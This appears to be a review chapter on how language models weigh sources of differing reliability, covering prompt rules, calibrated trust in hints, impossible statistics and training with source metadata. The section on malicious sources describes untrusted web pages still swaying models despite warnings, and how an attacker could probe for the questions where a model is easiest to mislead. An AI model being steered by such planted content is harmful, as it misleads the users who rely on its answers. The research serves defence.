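A developer can't easily retrain a commercial model but can change its prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested five versions of the prompt on three Qwen models:

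- The *base* version was the original prompt.
- The *sham* version added text of about the same length as the ledger described below, but with no relevant facts.
- The *restatement* version repeated the relevant facts in a paragraph, including each source's record and the origin of each report.
- The *ledger* version gave the same facts, arranged by source.
- The *rule* version added a general principle to the ledger.

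According to the principle, the model should consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. It should not treat reports based on the same evidence as corroborating each other, or decide the answer by text order alone. The principle was the same in every scenario and did not favour any answer.

The table gives the results for all 500 scenarios, in percentage points.

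| Prompt | Swap effect, Qwen3.5-9B | Swap effect, Qwen3.5-27B | Swap effect, Qwen3.6-27B | Order effect, Qwen3.5-27B | Order effect, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 41.8 | 26.7 |
| Sham | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Restatement | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Restating facts that were already in the prompt made the two larger models more responsive to the sources' records. Arranging those facts by source did not clearly change the swap effect further. The rule then added 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 in Qwen3.6-27B. These models could already identify the better source, so they seem to have lacked an instruction to use that information.

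Irrelevant text produced more than half of the fall in the order effect, so the fall needs a different explanation. Perhaps putting more text between the reports and the question was enough. Without the sham version, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the restated facts.

The 9B model identified the better record in about 86% of cases, but its swap effect never rose above 0.6 points. It did respond to another part of the rule, changing its choices by 36 points with the ledger and 58 with the rule when a separate observation replaced a shared one. Its order effect was larger with every kind of added text than with the base prompt.

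The changes also had side effects in the larger models. Restating the facts reduced the effect of a separate observation on Qwen3.5-27B from 59 points to 45, and the rule then raised it to 73. The rule also reduced the effect of event times on this model from 82 points to 71.

Zhang and colleagues warn that relying more on a cue does not necessarily lead to better decisions. A model that always followed the source with the better record would be wrong whenever that source's report was out of date or described a different binder. The rule names the same factors the experiment measures, so the larger swap effect shows that the models can follow the instruction but does not show that their answers became more accurate. The researchers tested the rule on only one family of models and did not try it on GPT-5.4, which identified the better record every time but rarely used it.

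If the prompt doesn't include a verified record of a website's accuracy, a model has to rely on what it learned about the site in training. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this in about 670,000 trials by telling 13 models that a named source had given a certain answer. How far the models shifted in response was almost unrelated to the source's reliability, and the source's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability. Simple instructions, such as asking a model to rate the source's reliability before answering, improved some aspects of performance.

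### Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog

Even a swap effect of 100 points doesn't show that a model has *calibrated trust*. GPT-6 Sol would have scored 100 whether it treated the better source as infallible or as only slightly better than the other. Measuring how much weight a model gives a source requires probabilities. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) estimated these for three small open models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B, by asking the same questions hundreds of times.

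They gave each model 800 exam questions with four options. For each question they picked one option, which could be right or wrong, and added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)." In other versions, the hint came from "my friend" or "my dog". The models reasoned before each answer. The researchers compared how often they chose the hinted option with and without the hint, then converted the difference to log-odds. If a model chose the option k times in n attempts, they used

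log-odds = ln((k + 0.5)/(n − k + 0.5))

The added halves keep the result finite when k is 0 or n. They also limit the size of the measured shift when the model already chooses the option almost every time, so the researchers focused on options with an original probability between 10% and 90%.

In this range, each source produced almost the same average shift whatever the original probability. The nine lines fitted to the log-odds with the hint against the log-odds without it had slopes between 0.92 and 1.09, and an exactly constant shift would give a slope of 1. Over all 800 questions, the professor's hint added an average of 3.86 to the log-odds in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. The dog's hint added 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, and the friend's hint had nearly the same effect as the dog's. An option that Qwen originally chose 20% of the time would rise to 92% after a typical hint from a professor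 and 73% after one from a dog.

The hint mostly left the relative probabilities of the other options unchanged. Suppose a model gives four options 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a hint multiplies the odds of the last one by nine. That option rises to 50%, while the others fall to about 22%, 17% and 11%, so the first is still twice as likely as the third. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern for a source whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options.

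The averages therefore look rational in form, but the shifts varied widely between questions. Guo and colleagues describe the shift as

shift = strength of the source + susceptibility of the question and option

Under Bayes' rule, the second term should be zero if a source is equally reliable on every question. But the dog's hint tended to have the most influence on the same questions as the friend's, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. Using a model's responses to two sources on a question to predict its response to the third reduced the prediction error to about a third to a quarter of its size. A hint's influence on these models therefore depends partly on the question, regardless of who gives the hint.

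Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a less rational pattern. In their nine models, the original preference between the suggested answer and the correct one kept only 20 to 65% of its strength once the model received evidence. If a model choosing between two options kept 50%, a belief of 90% would fall to 75% before counting the effect of the evidence itself. Guo and colleagues found almost no such loss. The difference may come from the method, because Kawada and Kellis calculated this measure from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, while Guo and colleagues counted the answers a model gave after reasoning.

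### Sources with a stated accuracy

A professor or a friend has no exact reliability, so Guo and colleagues also tested a source with a stated accuracy, r. The prompt described an "independent predictor" that is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If the hinted option is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If another option is correct, the predictor names the hinted one with probability (1 − r)/3. The ratio of these probabilities gives the correct shift:

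shift = ln(3r/(1 − r))

A predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so the formula gives a shift of ln(1), or 0. The shift is 1.10 at 50% accuracy and 4.04 at 95%. Below 25% it is negative, because the predictor's choice is then evidence against the option, and at 0% the choice rules the option out.

The formula also gives the source accuracy that would justify each model's average response to the earlier hints. Qwen's response to the dog would be right for a source with 79% accuracy, and Gemma's for one with 73%. For the professor, the figures are 94% for Qwen and 91% for Gemma.

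The researchers tested Qwen and Gemma on 200 questions each. They changed the stated accuracy but kept the hinted options the same.

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 1% | −3.50 | 2.83 | 1.68 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 1.95 |
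| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the shift. The increase added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, or about 25% and 7% of the correct amount. Qwen's response to the 95% predictor was almost exactly right, so Qwen would have looked well calibrated in a test that used only that predictor.

The models' responses were furthest from the formula when the predictor was bad. Qwen chose the selected options 49% of the time without a hint, and 79% of the time when a predictor that was supposedly always wrong named them. Gemma's share rose from 49% to 73%.

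The models could respond to evidence against an option when the prompt stated it directly. When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* a certain option, the average shift was −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. The models apparently had trouble inferring that a very inaccurate predictor's suggestion should count against the suggested option.

The formula assumes that the model accepts the description of the predictor. A person might reasonably doubt that a predictor is always wrong, since always avoiding the right answer requires knowing it. But this doubt could not justify the response to the 25% predictor, which is plausible and provides no information, or explain why Gemma responded almost identically to predictors with 25% and 75% accuracy.

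### Malicious sources and warnings

Guo and colleagues next attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The average shift was still positive, at about 0.44 in both models. This is much smaller than the shift for the dog, but it would be correct for a source that is right 34% of the time, which is better than guessing. A source trying to mislead should be right less often than a guesser, so the shift should be negative.

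The average combines different responses to the malicious actor's hint. In one example, Gemma treated the hint as an instruction it had to obey, and in another it rejected the hint because of its source. Responses to ordinary hints partly predicted the questions on which a malicious hint would have the most effect. From 425 questions on which the hint to Qwen pointed to a wrong answer, the researchers selected the 20% on which a friend's hint had swayed it most. On these, the malicious hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 19 points, compared with 6 for a similar random selection. An attacker could therefore use harmless-looking hints to find the questions on which a model is easiest to mislead.

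The researchers put the professor's or the dog's opinion in a mock page from a question-and-answer site to imitate a system that fetches documents. Nearly all of these hints pointed to wrong options. The page format raised Gemma's average shift for the dog from 1.91 to 3.18, while Qwen's fell slightly, from 2.23 to 2.01. The researchers then added a warning outside the page that the excerpt was untrusted and the model should not rely on its suggested answer. The warning reduced the shifts by 1.0 to 2.0, but all of them stayed positive. The smallest was Qwen's shift of 0.99 for the dog, which would be appropriate for a source with 47% accuracy.

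A warning therefore helps, but it doesn't make these models ignore an untrusted page. If the developer already knows a page is unreliable, it would be safer to remove it before the model reads it. These results come from models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, because repeating every question hundreds of times with larger ones would have been very expensive. Much larger models may respond differently.

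### Whether reward training explains the response

Guo and colleagues suggest that the models may follow hints from poor sources because their training rewarded following hints in general.

Suppose developers give a model a reward of R whenever it chooses the hinted option, and a penalty with weight β for moving away from its original behaviour. The model then scores best by adding R/β to the log-odds of the hinted option, whatever the question or source. With R = 1 and β = 0.6, this adds 1.67 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 5.3.

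This result compares the model before and after training on the same prompt with a hint, whereas the experiments compared a trained model's answers with and without a hint. The researchers connect the two with the formula

Δ = A + B − C

Here Δ is the trained model's response to the hint, and A is the original model's. B is the change that training makes to answers with the hint, and C is the change it makes to answers without it. Training can change the answers to questions without the hint even if it never uses such questions, because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. For example, if A is 1, B is 1.67 and C is 0.5, then Δ is 1 + 1.67 − 0.5 = 2.17.

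The researchers tested the idea on a small artificial model with 800 invented questions and two sources. One source was right 25% of the time, so its hints contained no information. The other was right about 47.5% of the time, which justifies a shift of 1. The model first learned to give both sources the correct weight. They then rewarded it equally for following either source. Afterwards, it clearly followed the uninformative source, but still followed the better one more. The language models showed the same pattern in their responses to the dog and the professor.

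The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma, whose training records the researchers did not have. They also chose which stage of the artificial model's training to analyse because its results resembled those of the language models, which makes the resemblance weaker evidence.

Rewards for following hints could explain why Qwen trusts a predictor that is only guessing, but not why it hardly distinguishes between good and bad predictors. In the simplest form of this account, B is the same for every source and C doesn't depend on the source, so training would raise the response to every predictor by the same amount and leave the difference between the 5% and 95% predictors unchanged. If the original models had responded correctly, that difference would have stayed at 5.89. Either the original models already had this problem,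 or their training was more complicated than in this simple account.

Subtracting 2.70 from all of Qwen's shifts would correct its response to the 25% predictor. But its shifts would then be −0.17 for the 5% predictor and 1.29 for the 95% predictor, when they should be −1.85 and 4.04, so Qwen would now give far too little weight to a good source.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, used Bayes' rule to separate agreement with a user from reasonable responses to evidence. They found that the harm from sycophancy depends on whether a model generally changes its beliefs too much or too little. Adjusting the models' probabilities afterwards brought them closer to Bayes' rule, and further training reduced both sycophancy and departures from the rule.

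## How models treat sources that report impossible statistics

When a source's track record is unknown, a reader can still judge it by what it reports. An analyst who explains how she reached a figure usually deserves more trust than one who only states it. But the explanation should count against her if it contains numbers that can't be right.

### Relevance and style as grounds for trust

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which features of a web page influence a model's answer. They collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find pages on both sides. They then showed a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told it to answer using only that text. A paragraph's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons in which the model gave the paragraph's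 answer. If a paragraph is paired with six opposing paragraphs, in both orders, and the model gives its answer in nine of the twelve comparisons, its win rate is 75%.

The researchers edited the paragraphs and measured the change in win rate. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Features that people find persuasive, such as scientific references, had little effect or a slightly negative one. The models' own ratings of single paragraphs on a five-point scale had little relation to the win rates.

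A relevant page is worth reading, but its relevance is little reason to believe it. The added sentence contained no evidence about aspartame, and any website owner could add a similar one. Ignoring references is easier to defend, because a model that can't open them can't check whether they support the claim. These were also early chat models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4.

Newer models still have trouble judging how relevant one scientific result is to another. In the drug experiments that Igoe and colleagues used, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave too little weight to results from different drugs that work the same way. They gave too much weight to summaries of activity across all genes, which bear only indirectly on the gene in question.

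### Four estimates in a message thread

All the results in those experiments were real. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models notice impossible statistics. It placed six models in a simulated workplace chat, where four sources gave different estimates and a manager asked the model for a single number. In one setting, an investment firm wants to know what share of its customers a software company keeps. A senior partner estimates 85%, a bank 82%, one of the company's customers 80%, and the firm's own analyst 49%. The other settings concern the return on an advertising campaign and the share of a county's residents who have an infection.

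Only the wording of the analyst's message matters here. The simplest version gives just the estimate. Others describe a suitable method, such as using 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts, with valid statistics, impossible statistics or none. The remaining versions describe an unsuitable method in technical language.

The valid version of the retention message gives a 95% confidence interval of 46 to 52%. Such an interval shows how far the estimate might be off because the analyst saw only a limited number of customers. The impossible version gives 48.97 to 49.03%, which is only 0.06 percentage points wide. The usual formula for the margin on each side is

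1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the estimated share and n is the number of customers. For 49% and 2,400 customers, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51/2,400), or 2.0 percentage points. A realistic interval would therefore run from about 47 to 51%. To get the reported interval, the analyst would have needed more than 10 million customers. With 2,400, a single customer changes the share by 0.04 points, so the interval leaves room for hardly more than one.

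The flaw in the advertising message is harder to see. The analyst compared seven areas that saw the advertisements with seven that did not, and reports a *p-value* of 0.00003, the probability of a result at least as strong if the advertisements had no effect. One way to calculate it is to compare the result with those from every other way of dividing the areas into two groups of seven. There are 3,432 possible divisions, so the smallest possible p-value with this method is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But nothing in the message shows that the analyst used this method, and a more conventional test could give a figure as small as the one reported, so a model that accepts the figure is not clearly making a mistake.

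In the infection message, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between virus levels in wastewater and cases in clinics. Both measurements are too noisy to correlate that strongly. Pradhan and Goley put the maximum at about 0.75 and the highest published figure at about 0.87. Recognising this flaw requires some knowledge of such data, whereas the retention figure is obviously impossible.

### How much influence the impossible figures had

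Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence on the model's estimate with the score

influence = (ŷ − c)/(a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's and c is the average of the others. In the retention example, a is 49 and c is 82.3. If the model answers 60%, the score is (60 − 82.3)/(49 − 82.3), or 0.67, which means that the analyst moved the answer two thirds of the way from the others' average to her own figure. A model that simply averaged all four estimates would answer 74% and score 0.25.

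When the other three sources disagreed with the analyst, adding a suitable method and valid statistics to a bare estimate raised the score by 0.45 on average. Technical language from an unsuitable method had almost no effect. Revealing conflicts of interest changed the score by only about 0.02, but some of these disclosures were easy to miss, such as "They came in on the B", meaning that a company had invested in an earlier funding round.

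Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. For example, if describing the method gave a score of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.50, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.47. Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics should add nothing. Even a model that believes the narrow interval should not treat the two versions of the retention message alike, because an estimate that precise should almost settle the question.

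The 74% combines three settings with very different results. The researchers also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, where 25% means equal influence. The table gives this share for the retention setting, averaged over cases where other sources agreed with her and cases where none did.

| Model | Method only | Method and valid statistics | Method and impossible statistics |
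|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |

The impossible interval added nothing for Opus and Sonnet, which is how Pradhan and Goley think a rational reader should respond, and 1 point for GPT-5.4. Averaged over the six models, it added about 5 points, compared with about 18 for a valid interval. In the other two settings, the impossible statistics gave the analyst at least as much influence as the valid ones in every model. A correlation of 0.97 looks better than one of 0.71 to a reader who doesn't notice the flaw. The models therefore at least partly discounted the plainly impossible interval, but not the statistics that take specialist knowledge to reject.

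The results for Opus were similar when the researchers asked which source it would rely on most, without asking for a number. In the retention setting, Opus chose the analyst 94% of the time when she described only her method, 98% when she added valid statistics and 52% when she added impossible ones. In the last case, it named her as the least trustworthy source 31% of the time. But Haiku chose her more often when she gave the impossible interval (76%) than when she gave no statistics (51%).

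### Noticing a flaw and trusting the source anyway

Pradhan and Goley tested whether the models could recognise the flaws by showing them the analyst's message alone and asking for a review of any statistical issues. All six models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw. They also checked how often the models questioned the statistic in their reasoning when it appeared in the thread, except for GPT-5.4, whose reasoning was not available.

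| Model | Retention, alone | Retention, in thread | Advertising, alone | Advertising, in thread | Infection, alone | Infection, in thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15.4% | 15% | 1.3% | 96% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 29.4% | 7% | 2.4% | 97% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23.7% | 0% | 0.8% | 84% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 16.3% | 1% | 5.4% | 93% | 3.9% |
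| OLMo 3.1 32B | 97% | 12.4% | 0% | 0.6% | 75% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | – | 23% | – | 20% | – |

The infection setting gives the clearest evidence that models can fail to use their ability to spot a flaw. Five models usually spotted the flaw when they reviewed the message alone, but rarely mentioned it when they combined the sources. In the advertising setting, they had little ability to spot the flaw.

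Models often endorsed the analyst even when they questioned the statistic. Depending on the model, they did so in 48 to 77% of these cases in the retention setting and 84 to 96% in the advertising setting. In the infection setting, the figure was 32% for OLMo and 75 to 96% for the others. In one example, Sonnet wrote that the narrow interval was suspicious, but then decided to give the analyst significant weight and estimated 52 to 55%, an influence score of 0.82 to 0.91. The doubt it disclosed seems to have had little influence, whereas earlier sections described influences that models do not disclose.

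An AI judge classified the reasoning, and its labels are only a rough guide. In a sample of 100 texts, the judge found questioning in 21 and a human reader found it in 24, but both found it in only 13 of the same texts. The overall rates are probably about right, even though many individual labels are wrong.

Unlike the thread, the review left out the other sources and told the model to look for statistical problems. The comparison alone therefore doesn't show whether the models failed because there were several sources or because nobody had asked them to check. A person asked for a quick estimate may also overlook an error that she would catch as a reviewer.

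### Whether instructions make models more selective

Pradhan and Goley tested this by adding instructions to the thread. A general instruction to evaluate all sources critically had little effect. A second told the model to check that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that were not. The third was a checklist of the kinds of flaw used in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample, and it told the model to give less weight to any source that failed. They call the checklist deliberately unrealistic, because a developer would rarely know the flaw in advance.

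They conclude that the instructions produced "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment", but the scores in their table do not support this for the checklist. The columns below show the influence scores with valid and impossible statistics, and the gap between them, when no other source agreed with the analyst.

| Model | Valid, before | Impossible, before | Gap | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist | Gap |
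|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The gap widened in all six models. In GPT-5.4, the checklist lowered the score by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones. In Opus, the score fell by 0.39 and 0.18. Pradhan and Goley would accept an instruction as selective only if trust in valid statistics did not fall at all, which is a strict standard. It is also unclear whether any fall is a mistake. The experiment has no true retention rate, so there is no correct score for a sound analysis, and an analyst whom three other sources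 contradict may deserve less than 0.68.

The checklist helped the other models less than the gaps suggest. Haiku trusted impossible statistics about as much with the checklist as without it, and Qwen and OLMo trusted them more. Their gaps widened because their trust in valid statistics rose by more. The checklist may have drawn their attention to the only source with statistics. An impossible figure would therefore have misled Qwen and OLMo more with the checklist than without it.

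The second instruction is a more realistic defence because it doesn't name the flaw. It widened the gap in Opus from 0.01 to 0.20, so Opus seems to have failed originally partly because nobody had asked it to check. In the other five models, the gap changed by at most 0.04. Pradhan and Goley give no margins of error for these changes, so the smallest may be due to chance. The general rule that Zhang and colleagues added to their prompts had a much larger effect, but it was about using accuracy records that the models could already read, while here the model must first do a calculation or recall a fact.

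A system could instead have the model review each source separately before combining them. This would use the ability most models showed with the retention and infection messages. But the models also criticised every valid message, so the system would need a way to tell fatal flaws from routine complaints.

### Signals inside the models

Pradhan and Goley also looked for signs of these judgements in the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo. They recorded each model's activity as it finished reading threads with suitable and unsuitable methods, and used the difference between the two averages as a simple detector, called a *probe*. They built each probe in one setting and tested it in another, to see if the signal was general. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

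Probes for telling suitable methods from unsuitable ones scored an average of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe built on retention messages could therefore usually recognise a suitable method in an infection message, although the two share few words. Probes for telling valid statistics from impossible ones averaged 0.52 in Qwen and 0.56 in OLMo. The models seem to represent the style of an analysis in a general way, but not whether its numbers are possible.

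The second result is more simply explained by differences between the errors than by a failure to check. There's no obvious reason why a model should represent a narrow interval, a small p-value and a high correlation in the same way. Within the retention setting alone, a probe could distinguish valid from impossible intervals almost perfectly in OLMo, even in the thread. So OLMo represented the two messages differently, though perhaps only because their digits differed.

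Pradhan and Goley also report that validity probes worked across settings when the models read the message alone, with average scores of 0.87 in Qwen and 0.88 in OLMo. They infer that the thread suppresses this signal. But they counted consistently wrong probes as successful. For example, a probe built on infection messages scored 0 because it ranked every impossible retention interval on the wrong side, and they converted that score to 1. Without this conversion, the averages are about 0.40 in Qwen and 0.46 in OLMo. A signal that reverses between settings is more likely to reflect how the numbers look than whether they are valid.

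Probes show what information is present, but they don't show whether the model uses it. In a further test on Qwen, the researchers scrambled the model's internal representation of the analyst's description, then restored it piece by piece to see which parts brought back the original estimate. The description strongly affected the estimate when no other source agreed with the analyst, but hardly affected it when most sources did. The results were almost the same for valid and impossible statistics. Because Qwen had to answer without reasoning, the test cannot explain why a model that has written down its doubt still follows the analyst.

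Reasoning did not remove the problem in the four models tested with and without it. Later training helped only slightly. The researchers compared four stages of OLMo's training, from the first training on example answers to the last round of reinforcement learning. The difference in influence between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, but the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

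### Flawed studies and invented facts

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tested 24 models on medical evidence rather than in simulated workplaces. Systematic reviews combine the results of many studies and give less weight to badly designed ones. Unlike human experts, the models did not become sceptical when studies had design flaws. These flaws were real, so the failure occurs even when researchers have not made up the numbers.

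*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) suggests that models are better at detecting missing information than false information. For instance, a model may detect that a problem leaves out a price, but accept an invented price and use it to finish the sum. Detection rates for unsupported content varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on whether models could calculate with it. Similarly, if an analyst reports an estimate of 49% with an impossible interval, a model can include the 49% in its average without checking the interval.

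That paper also found that telling a model to check questions can make its responses worse. When the small model Gemma 4 E2B had to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%. The share of questions with contradictory premises that it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one small model, and Opus responded much better to the instruction to verify statistics.

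## Teaching models which sources are reliable

The prompts and checks in the previous sections apply when a model reads its sources. Developers could also train a model earlier on text that shows which sources tend to be right, or build a retrieval system that keeps its own reliability scores and uses them to select and weight documents.

### Agreement with trusted publishers

Ordinary training may already teach a model to side with reliable sources. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues tested this on three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They define *trusted source alignment* as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers on disputed or uncertain questions. The trusted publishers they chose were fact-checking organisations that pass a yearly review of their fairness and openness. They collected 20,871 claims that these organisations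 had checked, including one that scribbling on a banknote makes it invalid.

About 14,000 of the claims had a clear verdict, and 88% of those were false, so a model could look accurate by always answering no. The researchers therefore averaged the share of true claims that a model accepted and the share of false claims that it rejected. A model that always answers no scores 50%. The smallest PaLM 2 scored 51% because it accepted only 5% of the true claims. The medium model scored 72% and the largest 80%.

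Larger models agreed with the fact-checkers more often, but this doesn't show that the models trusted them. The models' training data may have included the verdicts themselves, or more text supporting the fact-checkers' side than opposing it. To find out whether a model has learned to trust a source, researchers need facts that the model can't have learned elsewhere.

### Learning from two news outlets

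Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. The outlets disagreed about what each chatbot did. For example, one might report that a chatbot answers in German and the other that it names a country's capital. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a large model from 2020, on both outlets' descriptions of all 60 chatbots.

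For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions that named no outlet and matched one of the two reports, which showed which outlet was right. If TechNews was 90% reliable, the descriptions matched TechNews's report for 36 chatbots and BusinessNews's for the other four. The researchers then asked the model what the remaining 20 chatbots did. It had read only the two conflicting reports about each of these.

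| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had learned from its training text which outlet to follow, without any instruction to compare outlets. The 60% in the last row may be due to chance, since it averages five training runs with only 20 test chatbots.

TechNews is right 75% of the time, and exactly one outlet is right about each chatbot, so TechNews is always the better guess. Following it 92% of the time is therefore not a mistake. But as with GPT-6 Sol's perfect swap effect, choosing the better source doesn't show calibrated trust.

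The test also measured only whether models could recall descriptions. In other experiments by the same researchers, models were worse at acting on a description, for instance by answering in German, than at repeating it. The researchers also tried combining acting on descriptions with unreliable sources, but the early results were inconclusive.

### How a source's record affects later learning

In that experiment, the model learned the outlets' records and read the disputed reports in the same round of training. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues split these steps into separate rounds to test whether a source's record would change how much a model learned from that source later.

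They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases. A definition linked an alias to a person, as in "xyz Cleopatra", and began with one of two tags. The tags were random strings of six characters, so they had no meaning before training. The researchers mainly used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and trained it in two stages:

1. In the first stage, the model read definitions and also questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag fitted the answers. If xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag did not fit.
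2. In the second stage, the model read only definitions, with new aliases and new people. Some had the reliable tag and some the unreliable one.

When the researchers then asked questions about the new aliases, the model answered more of them correctly if the definition had the reliable tag. It had memorised both kinds of definition about equally well, so the difference came from how much it used them to answer questions. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

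They describe the differences as "small but significant", and the main result held over 20 training runs. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in a small model trained from scratch and in an image classifier. But it depended on wording, and in the more direct tests it disappeared unless the person's name came at the end of the definition.

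In the second stage, some definitions had a third tag that the model had never seen. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this. The first stage may have mostly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, rather than to trust the reliable one. However, when the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

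### Proposed causes

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two explanations, which could both be true. According to one, learning a definition also improves the answers to questions about its alias if training on the definition and training on the questions change the model's parameters in similar directions. The first stage may have made these directions more similar for definitions with the reliable tag.

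The researchers checked this after the first stage, before the model had read any of the new definitions. The directions were more alike for new definitions with the reliable tag when compared by angle, but not when compared by distance, possibly because the reliable tag also produced larger changes.

Theory suggests that training favours similar directions more strongly when each update uses few examples. As expected, the effect weakened when each update used more examples, and it almost vanished when each used nearly all of them. But the models also performed worse overall in those tests, which makes the result hard to interpret.

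The other explanation is that the model stores definitions with different tags in different places, and learns to retrieve only from where the reliable ones are. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the alias's tag from the model's internal activity as it read a question. The classifiers failed with the usual word order, even though the effect was present. The model is therefore unlikely to check the tag each time it answers, but it could still have learned to retrieve definitions from only one place.

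Both experiments used small artificial datasets and models that are now old. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* gives some reason to doubt that the effect is strong in practice. It found that larger and newer models had improved at moving towards true claims, but not at giving reliable sources more weight. Real training text seldom makes a source's record as clear as a tag does. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, notes that models often don't see several documents at once during training, let alone several on the same subject.

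### Adding web addresses to training text

A model can't learn how reliable a website has been if its training text doesn't show which website each page came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

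The table shows the average scores of models with 1.6 billion parameters on ten sets of questions. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads.

| Added to each document | Training text (tokens) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 billion | 55.7% |
| Nothing | 240 billion | 56.7% |
| Site address | 160 billion | 56.7% |
| Random code for each site | 160 billion | 56.7% |
| Topic, written by another model | 160 billion | 56.6% |
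| Only the ending, such as "org" | 160 billion | 56.2% |

The model needed a third less training text to reach the same score when each text came with its source's address. This shows that the model learned faster, but not that it got better at judging which sources to trust. None of the tests gave it two sources that disagreed, and topic labels, which contain no information about the source, worked almost as well as addresses.

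The random codes show that the model didn't need the meaning of an address, such as the reputation of Wikipedia's name. The model could still have learned which sites were useful, since the tags in the Krasheninnikov experiment were also random. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may give priority to useful sources, or may just organise the text better without any knowledge of quality. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

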